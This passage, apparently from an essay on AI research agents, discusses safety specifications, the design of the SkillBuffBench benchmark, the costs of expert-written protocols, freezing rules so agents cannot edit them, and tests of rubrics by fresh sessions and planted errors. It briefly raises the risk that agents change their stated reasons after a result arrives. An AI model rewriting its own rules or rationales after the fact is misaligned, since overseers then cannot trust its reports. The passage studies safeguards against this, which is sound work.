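| One programmer as safety lead | +26 |
| Specification and safety lead | +32 |

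The specification did not make agents more likely to test the complete program or discover its failures. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made agents more cautious in their own parts of the work. On a second task, a news recommender, the specification alone helped inconsistently, and combining it with a safety lead was again the most reliable approach.

This shows that a document written by one agent can improve the work of others. But the manager had an easier job than someone writing a research protocol, because the task description already stated the safety goal and gave a number for it, so the manager only had to pass it on. Someone writing a safety rubric has to work out what safety requires. The experiment also had no expert-written specification, so we can't tell whether an expert would have done better.

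### What SkillBuffBench could add

*SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is a test of skills on research tasks, but no results have been published yet. Its four tasks come from working scientists in biology and materials science, and each includes the skill that the scientist uses. In one, the agent has to calculate how fast oxygen moves through a material by fitting a curve to measurements. The fit can look successful and still give the wrong answer.

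The scoring method could be useful for alignment research because it replaces some expert judgement with a computed score, though an expert still has to prepare the test cases. A program compares the agent's numerical answers with known values and penalises the agent for giving a narrow margin of error around a wrong answer. If the data are too poor to support a conclusion, the correct answer is to say so.

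Each agent will work with no skill, with the expert's skill, and with a library of skills it has to search. It will do each with and without memories of earlier successes, which should show whether an agent's own records can replace an expert's skill. The plan is for 3,168 runs with 11 models and four harnesses. It includes no model-written skills, and adding them as a fourth condition would take another 1,056 runs. Four tasks would still be too few for general conclusions about research.

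### Practical responses and their costs

Experts could write just the core of a protocol and leave the methods to agents. The core would state what counts as success, which side effects are unacceptable, and when the agent must stop and ask. Chen and colleagues divided the work similarly, with researchers writing a briefing and agents supplying the methods. They paid their human researchers $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding its graphics processor. At those rates, an eight-hour day of expert writing costs as much as 300 hours of agent time. That expense is easier to justify for a rubric used in thousands of experiments than for a single plan. Prescribing every step in the core could also hold agents back, as the fixed workflow did.

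Some passages need protection from later edits, especially exceptions, thresholds and local facts, which models tend to lose when they rewrite a text. Agents could be allowed to propose changes to these passages but not make them. Chen and colleagues froze each mini-paper before its result arrived, so that an agent couldn't change its reasons afterwards. However, a protected mistake stays until a person corrects it. *MRFoundry* (2026) describes an agent system for MRI research that partly addresses this problem by storing each lesson with its evidence, its scope and the conditions for checking it again. Protecting a rule doesn't make agents follow it, so software should enforce the most important rules.

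To find out whether a protocol helps at all, researchers need to run the same agents without it. A full trial would compare no protocol, the agents' own protocol and an expert's. In Chen and colleagues' set-up, a run of five agents for 48 hours costs up to:

5 × 48 × $4 = $960

With 30 runs in each of the three conditions, the trial would cost up to $86,400, excluding graphics processors. A smaller trial would often miss a modest effect. The outcome measure must also come from someone other than the protocol's author, since otherwise the trial could end up judging the protocol by its own definition of success.

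A fresh-session test takes much less work. A new session receives the protocol without the author's reasoning and tries to carry it out, which quickly exposes missing files, undefined terms and skipped steps. Zhuang and colleagues use a related check in which a reviewer model, before seeing the draft, lists what the next step will need, so the draft can't influence the list. For research summaries, Bowkis and colleagues propose scoring how well another agent can predict the original conclusions from the summary alone. A pass is weak evidence if the reader is the same model as the author, because the reader may fill a gap without noticing or accept the same false assumption. A different model or a person makes a better reader.

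Fresh sessions can show that a rubric is usable, but not that it is right. To test whether it is right, experts could plant serious errors in some research reports, mix those reports with sound ones, and see whether a grader who follows the rubric can tell which are flawed. The experts should not see the rubric beforehand, or they may plant only the errors it mentions. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a similar exercise, as well as tests on finished research projects that are too recent to be in a model's training data. Both methods take a lot of expert time, and a grader who catches every planted error with the rubric may still miss the kinds that no expert thought to plant.
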